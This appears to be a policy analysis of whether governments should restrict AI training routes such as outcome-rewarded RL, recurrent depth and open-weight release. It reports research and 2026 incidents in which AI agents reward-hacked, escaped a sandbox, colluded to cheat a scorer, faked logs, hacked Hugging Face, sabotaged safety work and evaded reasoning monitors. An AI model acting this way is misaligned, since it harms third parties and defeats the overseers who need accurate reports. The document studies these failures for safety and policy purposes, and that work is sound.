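To train a model to be harmless, a developer can collect pairs of answers and ask people, or another model, which answer in each pair is less harmful. The developer then trains a scoring model to predict those judgments and uses its scores as the reward in RL. The same RL algorithm can be used to train a model to complete a month-long software project. A ban on RL would prevent both kinds of training and leave developers without one of their main tools for making models harmless.

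AI-run research, too, can improve safety methods as well as capability. Amodei expects the same AI systems, if suitably directed, to be among the best defenses against AI that other people build carelessly or misuse.

A narrower rule could avoid most of this problem by restricting what developers reward, how long the tasks last or how much RL they do. If the developer of the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example trains it to be harmless with a million prompts, 16 attempts at each and 1,000 tokens per attempt, the training involves 1.6 × 10^10 tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it about six, so the training uses roughly 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP, excluding the compute for scoring. This is about 4% of the MIRI draft's limit for post-training. For a model that uses a trillion parameters on every token, the same training would take 1.3 × 10^23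 FLOP and exceed the limit. A ceiling on the amount of RL therefore leaves plenty of room for safety training in small models but could prevent it in the largest, where it may matter most.

Companies have already slowed RL training without giving it up. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing theirs to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of 2026.

An exemption for safety training would be harder to write. A model rewarded for harmless answers may become harmless, or it may learn what its graders like to see. Cotra notes that outsiders can hardly tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. A developer claiming the exemption would at least have to show good results on tests it had not used in training.

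### Lost benefits and the race with China

The most powerful opponent of restrictions is the US administration. In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Trump took the same position in September, after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had called for a slowdown. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but worried about losing the lead to China, and said that winning would help deal with the risks.

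Trump then told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change (AFP, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). Four days later, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said that the United States would not slow down on AI and should not cooperate with China on it (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

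Amodei takes the risks far more seriously than the administration does but shares two of its concerns. He rejects a halt because it could mean losing AI's benefits or leaving powerful AI to authoritarian states. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

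The medical argument has weight because delay could lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. On the generous assumption that powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths, or about 0.4% of the 8 billion people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the probability of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. For someone who puts that probability at 10%, the delay would have to remove only one twenty-fifth of the risk. Someone who puts it below 0.4% should reject the delay, however well developers used the time.

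Amodei answers the objection about the race with China by saying that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. In the passage ABC News quotes, he compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. The comparison works if both countries slow down. If only one does, how much advantage it gives up depends on its lead. Trump says the United States leads "by a lot", which would make slowing down easier. If the lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, the United States could slow down alone only briefly.

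China may also be more willing to accept rules than this objection assumes. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN. That is still far from accepting a limit on a particular training method. The US position is not completely fixed either. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) notes that the safety accord AI companies signed at the White House mentions possible future "laws or regulations".

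Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, notes that the companies calling for a slowdown, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, together build most of the frontier models that the United States is using to compete with China. Their warning is more credible because they would bear much of the burden of a slowdown, but they might also profit from it. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) remarks that it would be convenient for Anthropic if competitors paused while its own revenue kept coming in.

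Finally, avoiding one route gives up much less than a halt does. A country that limited self-improvement could still train larger models and use AI to look for new drugs. The objection is much stronger against MIRI's treaty than against a narrow restriction, unless the restricted route would have brought most of the progress.

### Resilience instead of limits

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think both the AI industry and many of its critics pay too much attention to the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announce STABL, a nonprofit research organization that will study what slows or shapes AI's effects on society. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do.

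In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They called these technologies "normal" even though they had transformed society, and objected to treating AI as a separate species.

Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's strongest critics share that expectation, so they see slowing capability progress as the main way to keep society safe. Other people want technology to fit existing professions and institutions, even when change would help. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and use a broad range of defenses, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience, society's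 ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defense and want to make it central.

They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes resilience more attractive than restrictions on training. Suppose a rule delays a dangerous hacking ability by a year. If hospitals and power companies still have the same weak software at the end of that year, the delay has achieved little. If they fix it, they are safer from every attacker, regardless of how the attacker's model was trained or whether its developer signed an agreement. They can do this without anyone first ranking training methods or persuading China to sign.

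Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is as close to running its own research as many benchmarks suggest. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended work. When they first tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with better models, and they take the possibility of self-improvement seriously. The result is compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, because AI can speed up research a great deal while people still choose the questions and write the papers.

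The main difficulty with relying on resilience is that it takes time to build. Amodei fears a takeover of the internet within six to twelve months, which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and institutions rarely reform that quickly. If people and organizations change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues believe, society has more to gain from slower progress in AI. They acknowledge that slowing change can provide valuable time, and object mainly when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

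Their account of medicine also weakens the argument that any delay would lead to more deaths. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. If trials limit the pace, a year's delay in better models would delay cures by less than a year, and faster trials might save more lives than faster AI.

Resilience helps least against a permanent loss of control, since people could not recover from it. Better-defended networks would still make it harder for an AI system to seize control. Kapoor and colleagues therefore have a strong case for spending much more on resilience, but a weaker one for doing so instead of limiting the riskiest training.

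### No safe route to superintelligence

People who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares have the opposite reason to distrust a ranking. If anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods is likely to cause a catastrophe, whichever route they take, then a government that called one route "lower risk" would be encouraging companies to take it. Companies could cite the ranking in court and in their advertising. They would also move their effort to the approved routes, which is the substitution problem that Kaplan raised about perplexity.

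Tar ratings for American cigarettes are a discouraging precedent. From 1967, the Federal Trade Commission published machine measurements of the tar in each brand, and manufacturers advertised the low scores. Many smokers switched to "light" cigarettes instead of quitting, but inhaled more deeply and gained little or no health benefit. The commission withdrew its support for the measurements in 2008.

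Yet MIRI's own draft treaty also sorts methods, with a whitelist of training techniques and classes of banned and controlled research. Even a very strict regime needs such distinctions if it allows any AI development. The draft avoids much of the danger of false approval by also limiting the size of every training run, so whitelisting a technique does not allow a developer to build something larger.

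Some routes may also be more dangerous than others long before anyone reaches superintelligence. At the same level of capability, one route might produce agents that hide their plans while another produces models that people can still supervise. If governments will not agree to a full ban, avoiding the first route could prevent serious accidents and give researchers more time. People ranking routes for this purpose would need to judge only which were worse, not whether any were safe. They could also treat every new method as suspect until someone had examined it.

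Supporters of a treaty still have to decide whether a modest agreement is politically wise. It might establish the inspections and trust that a stronger one would need, or it might persuade voters that governments had dealt with the problem and so reduce pressure for a stronger one.

### Classifying without prohibiting

Much of the argument treats a list of dangerous routes as if it were a list of banned ones. But a government could attach very different consequences to the same classification. For RL on long tasks, they might be:

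| Consequence | What the developer would have to do | Cost if the method is no more dangerous than others |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report the tasks, rewards and computing power | Paperwork and some loss of secrecy |
| Extra testing | Let outside evaluators examine the model before wider use | Weeks or months of delay |
| Ban | Stop training models this way | Lost benefits, and a shift to routes that may be worse |

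Regulators need much less evidence to require disclosure of a training method than to ban it, because a mistaken disclosure rule does much less harm. A 20% chance that a method produces models that deceive their overseers might easily justify requiring a report and a few extra tests, but it would be a poor basis for a worldwide ban.

The objections about medical benefits, competition with China and the good uses of RL apply almost entirely to prohibition. Someone who accepts all three can still want developers to tell evaluators how they trained a model. The resilience argument is also compatible with disclosure, which would help STABL's research on self-improvement. The objections that the science is immature and that false approval is dangerous do apply to classification itself, but mainly to ranking routes with too much certainty or labelling some of them safe.

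Governments can also require tests without classifying training methods. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Those categories describe what might go wrong, whatever the training method. A classification of routes could still help evaluators decide which models to test most thoroughly.

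A testing requirement can still become a ban in practice if the law demands proof of safety that no developer can provide. Opponents may also fear that a later government would turn a reporting list into a list of forbidden methods without new evidence. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring a separate finding of danger and a separate vote before anyone used the list to prohibit a method.

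## Whether some training methods make more dangerous models

Even a duty to report a training method needs some reason for singling that method out. The best reason would be evidence that some methods produce more dangerous models than others of equal capability. Some methods might make models try more often to do things their developers would forbid, as critics of outcome-rewarded RL usually argue. Some might also make such attempts harder for people to notice, which is the worry about training that makes a model's reasoning unreadable.

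### What models learn when cheating pays

In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues told models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used RL to train them on tasks where the cheats worked. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than they were, though the coding tasks had rewarded none of this. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training a model in one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave worse in unrelated ways.

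Jose and Stastny, of Redwood Research, repeated the experiment on a smaller scale. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. Honest solutions would fail, but the model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into the code. The prompt hinted at both tricks. Training took only 24 steps, and by the end the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

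The researchers then measured misalignment in situations unrelated to the coding problems. An automated auditor drew the model into 101 scenarios designed to bring out bad behavior, and a second AI judge graded the transcripts on eight kinds of misconduct. In another test, the model learned that its operators were about to install a system that could detect misaligned AI, and it had information it could use as blackmail to stop them. In a third, it was a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. Jose and Stastny averaged the ten scores into one, with higher scores indicating worse misalignment.

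Misalignment rose at about the same time as cheating. In runs where the model learned to cheat, misalignment scores ended between 0.25 and 0.36, while runs where it never learned to cheat showed no comparable rise. Two changes to the training kept misalignment low. One was to repair the environment so that the tricks no longer worked. The other was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, for example that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learns to cheat, but its misalignment scores stay close to those of models that never learned to. Inoculation prompting was also the most reliable of the remedies that Anthropic's researchers had tried.

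The usual explanation is that a model that cheats against its developers' wishes learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules, while one that cheats with permission learns only to follow an odd instruction. If so, the harm comes from what the model learns about itself from the reward, and a developer can get a much safer model from the same algorithm and rewards by changing one sentence in the prompt.

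Inoculation prompts are less dependable than this suggests. In another replication in 2026, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from them on the models they tested. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened the prompts' effect, and that developers might struggle to predict which prompts would work.

A remedy that has failed can also appear to work if a developer only asks the model for its opinions. Jose and Stastny tried to give the model the same permission before RL began, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents.

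These experiments make cheating unusually easy to learn, since the prompt describes the tricks and the tests reject honest work. In ordinary training a model has to find the flaw itself. To study how little help it needs, Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an environment of mathematical puzzles. They could count cheats exactly because they checked separately whether a solution passed the tests and whether it was correct. A model learned to cheat even when only 1% of the examples it imitated before RL contained cheating. RL then strengthened the habit and spread it to other kinds of task.

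A calculation shows why such a small amount can matter. Suppose cheating earns more reward than honest work, so each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.5. If the model starts by cheating in one attempt in a hundred, it will cheat in half of its attempts within 12 rounds. If it starts with one attempt in ten thousand, that takes 23 rounds. Making the behavior a hundred times rarer at the start only doubles the time it takes to spread. If developers fix the flaw, cheating earns nothing extra and the odds stop growing.

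### The Hugging Face incident

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several models, including a frontier model, could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt examine what the agents had done. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the opening of their report. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, which included the agents' written reasoning.

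Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings for Redwood, writes that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours the agents found a general way to obtain the answers. But they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that the scoring software would reject an answer if it detected cheating, so they spent days making the cheating look legitimate. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

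According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version of the scorer did not make the check the agents expected, so this work gained them nothing. Some agents identified the attack as unethical and refused to take part.

The agents tried to alter records of their actions, yet Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. According to Fortune (2026), Redwood called the behavior score-seeking misalignment, as opposed to a longer-term scheme. One would expect roughly this behavior from training that rewards results regardless of how the model gets them. It lends some support to Cohen and colleagues' worry about agents that pursue reward over long periods, since these agents pursued a high score for days, but it doesn't show that they had any aim beyond the test.

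The independent investigators could not establish why the model had become like this. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration during the attack, but excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's own inquiry. Evidence about the cause therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. The company reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the model and found that complicated forms of cheating had become more frequent, including searching for hidden files and probing the surrounding systems. The training had then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. That caution is reasonable, because the evidence comes from a single run with no comparison.

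OpenAI also blames tasks that the agents could not solve and had not learned to abandon. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company suspects that the unauthorized communication began as a side effect of training other agents to work in teams.

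Much of the danger came from the way OpenAI ran the test. It had not applied the protections it gives its customers' models. In a later experiment, the company found that its usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during these tasks. OpenAI was already using software that reads agents' reasoning to monitor many of its training runs, but had not used it on this test. The version in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. One OpenAI team had seen early signs in May, but the people who later handled the first security alert did not recognize how important those signs were.

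Anthropic had a similar problem. According to Fortune, its Mythos 5 model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. Fortune also reports that both companies named their RL environments as a source of the problem. Flawed environments are one reason Kaplan considers RL the riskier approach.

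According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. If the logs also recorded how each model was trained, researchers could start to see whether some methods appear more often than their share of use would predict. Every leading company now uses RL on nearly every frontier model, so the fact that misbehaving models were trained with RL is weak evidence that RL makes models more dangerous.

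### How OpenAI and Anthropic slowed RL

OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on the models it meant to release and put its largest planned RL run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of August the large run was still on hold while the company trained smaller models to see how they behaved. OpenAI now requires software to monitor a model's reasoning during any RL that gives it tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. It is also expanding its use of scoring that considers how a model did a task and rewards the model for saying that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

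Fortune (2026) reported that the new controls would increase the computing power needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%. OpenAI said the controls were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, although the incident had made them more urgent. The company was also preparing for Astra, a new model that it had judged a critical cybersecurity risk.

Anthropic's public position changed. In mid-August the company said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that, after three incidents it had reported in July, it had stopped using its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this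 training had resumed by September, but some environments were still awaiting human review or better monitoring tools.

The people with the best access to the evidence thus treated RL as a method that needed better conditions. They stopped it, checked the environments, added monitoring and resumed most of it. Both companies depend commercially on RL, so their decision to resume is weaker evidence than their decision to stop. Still, the pauses show that a developer can sort RL environments by risk and hold back the riskiest without giving up the rest, which is roughly what a narrow rule would require of every developer.

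### A bad method or careless use?

Most of this evidence counts against rewarding results in environments where models can score higher by cheating. Jose and Stastny used the same model and the same kind of RL throughout, and the misalignment largely disappeared when they closed the loopholes or changed the prompt. A ban on outcome-rewarded RL would therefore also forbid versions that did no measurable harm in this experiment.

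Evidence from newer models supports the same conclusion. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, although it is more capable. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If RL made models steadily worse, one would expect newer models to cheat and break rules more often. The improvement could be partly an illusion, because a model may have learned to behave well on tasks that look like tests.

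But even careful companies may reward cheating. A company that trains on 10,000 environments and gets 99% of them right still has 100 that reward cheating. Stronger models will also find flaws that reviewers missed. During the training behind the Hugging Face incident, an agent asked to recreate a piece of software found an unknown weakness in the testing system, used it to copy the original, and received a high reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of local bugs, because large models can reason about how people evaluate them.

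The risk depends on how fast developers can find flaws compared with how fast their models can. Longer tasks in subjects that are hard to check probably make this worse, since nobody can list every acceptable way to run a business for a month. A rule could let developers use RL freely on short tasks with reliable checks, and require outside review and constant monitoring for long tasks with a single reward at the end. The existing evidence is enough to justify that kind of rule, but not a ban on the long tasks, because the experiments that isolate the cause used short ones.

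### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Training that hides a model's reasoning removes one way to detect whether its goals are harmful, even if it doesn't make those goals worse. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is the main statement of this problem. The many signatories of this position paper include Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

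Their argument starts from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer passes lists of numbers up through a stack of layers to produce a token. Within one pass, results from the higher layers cannot go back down to the lower ones. To continue from an earlier conclusion, the model has to write something and read it back. If a model has 100 layers and a problem takes 1,000 steps that must be done in sequence, the model needs to write at least about ten tokens, even if each layer does a useful step.

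Hard problems thus force a model to use its chain of thought as working memory. Because models learn from human text, they normally write it in language people can follow. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the worst actions, such as sabotage that avoids detection, to need enough planning that a model has to write it out. On easier problems, a model may write out its reasoning only from habit. A monitor that relies on this habit can catch some misbehavior but cannot show that the model is safe.

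Developers can weaken this protection by letting the model compute more before it writes each token. One technique, recurrent depth, runs some of the layers several times. If 60 of the 100 layers run four times each, a single pass has 280 sequential steps, and the 1,000-step problem needs only about four tokens. The technique saves computing power, but people see less of the reasoning.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra used recurrent depth, which alarmed safety researchers. Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of the calculation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* treats this reply as easing the worst fears but still calls the design a step toward more opaque reasoning. Raschka points out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the chain of thought,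 and that a developer could get the same effect by building a larger model.

Raschka's point matters for any rule, because a ban on recurrent designs would still allow an ordinary model with enough layers to hide just as much reasoning. A limit on the number of steps a model can take before writing would treat the two alike, and developers could calculate that number from the design before training began. The limit would need careful wording, because in some recurrent designs later passes could read the deepest results of earlier ones directly. Hidden reasoning could then continue from token to token while the visible text was filler, and a limit on each pass would not restrict it.

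There is little direct evidence that recurrent depth has made any model more dangerous. The case against it rests on a solid argument from how transformers work and on a prediction, supported by the Hugging Face incident, that overseers will need to read models' reasoning. That justifies reporting and testing a new design. Whether it justifies avoiding one depends on how much hidden reasoning the design permits. A design that permits twice as much as GPT-4 is still far from one that never requires a model to write its reasoning down.

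### Penalties on what a model writes

A developer can also lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning without changing the model's design. When RL rewards only the result, a model gains nothing by making its chain of thought look good, so an intention to cheat often appears there in plain words. If the developer then penalizes those words, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by cheating without mentioning it, and the scoring software cannot distinguish between the two.

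Google did this by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. It was a small run, and Google did not use it for any model it released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

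| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Cheating probably increased, though counting only suspicious words would have suggested that it fell by more than half. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of cheats, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start, and silent cheats rose from 11 to 46.

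In a comparable run, where the software assigning the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. This is one small comparison, though, and the model may have changed in other ways too.

The damage depends on what a monitor is for. Suppose it catches every cheat the model mentions, and that the model mentions or omits each cheat independently of the others. If the model cheats ten times, the chance that it mentions none of them is about 4 in 100,000 even at the higher rate of silence, so developers would soon discover the habit. But if the danger is a single serious act, the monitor would now miss it more than a third of the time, compared with about one time in nine before.

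The case against this practice is perhaps the strongest of any that critics want developers to avoid. The harm follows from the way RL works, Google's figures are consistent with it, and a developer loses little by rewarding only the answer. Google says it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and cites the accident as an example of why.

Even here, Korbak and colleagues do not say developers should never grade a model's reasoning. Developers may want to do so to teach the model safer ways of thinking, or to supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. The researchers think it could be worth doing if it made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor.

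Keeping the reasoning completely separate from the reward would also be difficult. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can affect the reasoning too. Raters who see the reasoning may be influenced by it, and their ratings become part of the reward. If developers use a monitor to find cheats and repair the environments, over many training runs they may end up favoring cheats that the monitor misses. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a great deal of outcome-rewarded RL could cause reasoning to drift away from ordinary English, since nothing in the reward requires it to stay readable. This could happen even if the developer never penalized the reasoning.

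### How much the written reasoning reveals

A rule that protects readable reasoning is worth having only if people can learn something true from the reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raises doubts about this, and Korbak and colleagues agree that a chain of thought is an incomplete account of how a model reached its answer. They argue that it can still be useful as one safeguard among several.

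The Hugging Face incident supports them. In their reasoning, the agents wrote freely about cheating, joining a swarm and whether their actions were authorized. OpenAI later tested its monitors and found them very effective at flagging this activity, and the independent investigators used the same reasoning to work out why agents had joined the attack. The agents had a reason to hide things from the scorer, but apparently gave little thought to hiding them from people who might read their reasoning.

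A model that did try to hide might succeed. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI had found earlier models' lack of control over their written reasoning reassuring. It now reports that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors when testers told them to. It saw no sign that they could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the danger may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Cheng adds that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

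Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading a monitor but less likely to break the rules. Whether that makes it more or less dangerous depends on how much one trusts the tests of how likely it is to break them, and those tests become less informative if the model can control what it writes.

Researchers also lack an agreed measure of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that take little compute. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text. Another language model can grade both. These scores would reveal drift into private jargon or missing steps, but not a hidden motive, because a model could write out a complete and readable solution while leaving out why it chose to put a weakness in the code.

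Korbak and colleagues ask developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. If a new design made reasoning unreadable, the developer could decide whether to continue and would explain the decision publicly. These requests involve disclosure and extra testing, but they leave the final decision with the company. Astra shows both their value and their limits, since OpenAI published unfavorable results about monitoring and still released the model.

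### The legal case for readable reasoning

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it, and that developers should not gain capability at the expense of "scrutability", the ability of others to examine a system. Their case for protecting readable reasoning does not depend on proving that unreadable models behave worse. They begin with the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaped from an outside company's test and hacked several businesses.

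The law often treats the same act differently depending on what the person knew or intended. A false report to the police, for example, may be a crime, a mistake or the result of someone else's deception. A court deciding whether an AI agent's developer or user was at fault would likewise want to know whether the agent had misunderstood an instruction, obeyed a malicious one or ignored a restriction it had recognized. Readable reasoning may be the best evidence of this, as it was for the investigators at OpenAI. Without it, a developer could more easily say that nobody could have known what the agent was doing.

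This argument applies at every level of capability and does not require a forecast of catastrophe, so it may appeal to people who reject the case for a treaty. Like monitoring, it relies on written explanations, which can be incomplete or false, and a court might trust them too much. People's accounts of their own motives can also be incomplete or false, so courts compare them with other evidence. Courts could likewise compare an agent's reasoning with the record of its actions, if the agent could not have altered that record. In the Hugging Face incident, at least 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined contained command outputs that agents had deliberately faked, although the fake outputs investigators saw were obvious trials.

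### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares equally capable models produced by different kinds of training. Jose and Stastny compared RL that rewarded cheating with RL that didn't. Google compared two ways of applying a penalty. OpenAI studied one family of models after something had gone wrong. Ranking RL as more dangerous than larger pretraining would require a direct comparison of the two, which these studies don't provide.

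Companies could begin to study this question cheaply, using models they already have. Kaplan's figures put GPT-4.5 and o1 fairly close in overall capability, with much more of o1's capability coming from RL. Outside evaluators could run the same misalignment tests on both. The results would only be suggestive, because OpenAI may also have given the two models different safety training.

A proper experiment would start from one pretrained model and train copies of it in different ways.

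| Group | Further training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | Rewards for results, in environments like those companies now use |
| Careful RL | Rewards for results, in environments that reviewers have tried hard to break |
| RL with graded methods | Rewards for results and for how the model achieved them |
| Little RL | More pretraining, and imitation of good human work |

Researchers would stop training each copy when it reached the same score on tasks that no group had practiced. People would have to grade those tasks, because a model that had learned to cheat could otherwise reach that score early and look more capable than it was. All groups would get the same safety training. The examples for imitation could not come from models trained with RL unless someone had removed all the cheating, because Khalifa and Khan's result suggests that cheating in 1% of the examples would be enough to contaminate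 the group.

The researchers would then give every copy opportunities to cheat, exceed its permissions or undermine its overseers, using tests that the people who trained it had never seen. They would also teach some copies to misbehave in known ways and count how often a monitor noticed. If careful RL produced models as safe as those with little RL, while ordinary RL produced less safe ones, the problem would be careless use of RL. If models trained with careful RL were still clearly less safe than those with little RL, there would be a case against the method itself.

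Results vary between training runs, so one model of each kind would not be enough. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the scores of runs that differed only by chance ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. With that much variation, researchers would need about fifteen runs in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. Researchers could afford this many runs for a medium-sized model but not for a frontier one, and smaller models might not show the problems that matter most. The group with little RL might also never reach the target on long tasks, and researchers could then compare the groups only at a lower level of capability.

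Better measurements inside a single run could make up for some of this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in RL make a trait more or less common. If it works on frontier models, a developer could identify the environments that encourage deception and remove them before the trait spreads. The framework would not cover pretraining, but it could show which kinds of RL belong on a list of suspect methods, at a fraction of the cost of sixty training runs.

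## Whether open-weight release should be an avoided route

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can continue training it where the developer stopped. People who want to restrict certain training routes therefore have a reason to restrict release as well, even if the developer trained the model by approved methods.

### What the developer gives up

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer recall the model, ban users or repair weak safeguards. Other people can run copies on private machines that nobody monitors.

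Open-weight release also leaves many safeguards behind. Companies often screen requests and answers with separate software on their own servers, which does not come with the weights, as 刘 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The weights do keep the effects of refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, and according to AISI this often reverses refusal training easily. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open models, but CAISI warned that people who host such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

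Retraining can add abilities too. According to Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai announced it less than two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Outsiders would have lacked Z.ai's training environments and experience, but they could have started from the published GLM-5.2.

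### A shortcut to a forbidden step

Suppose the leading companies agree not to use outcome-rewarded RL on long tasks, and a developer outside the agreement wants to do 10^23 FLOP of it. The developer first needs a strong model. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would need 68 days to train a similar model and then do the RL. If the developer downloaded K2.5 instead, the cluster would need 28 hours to do the RL.

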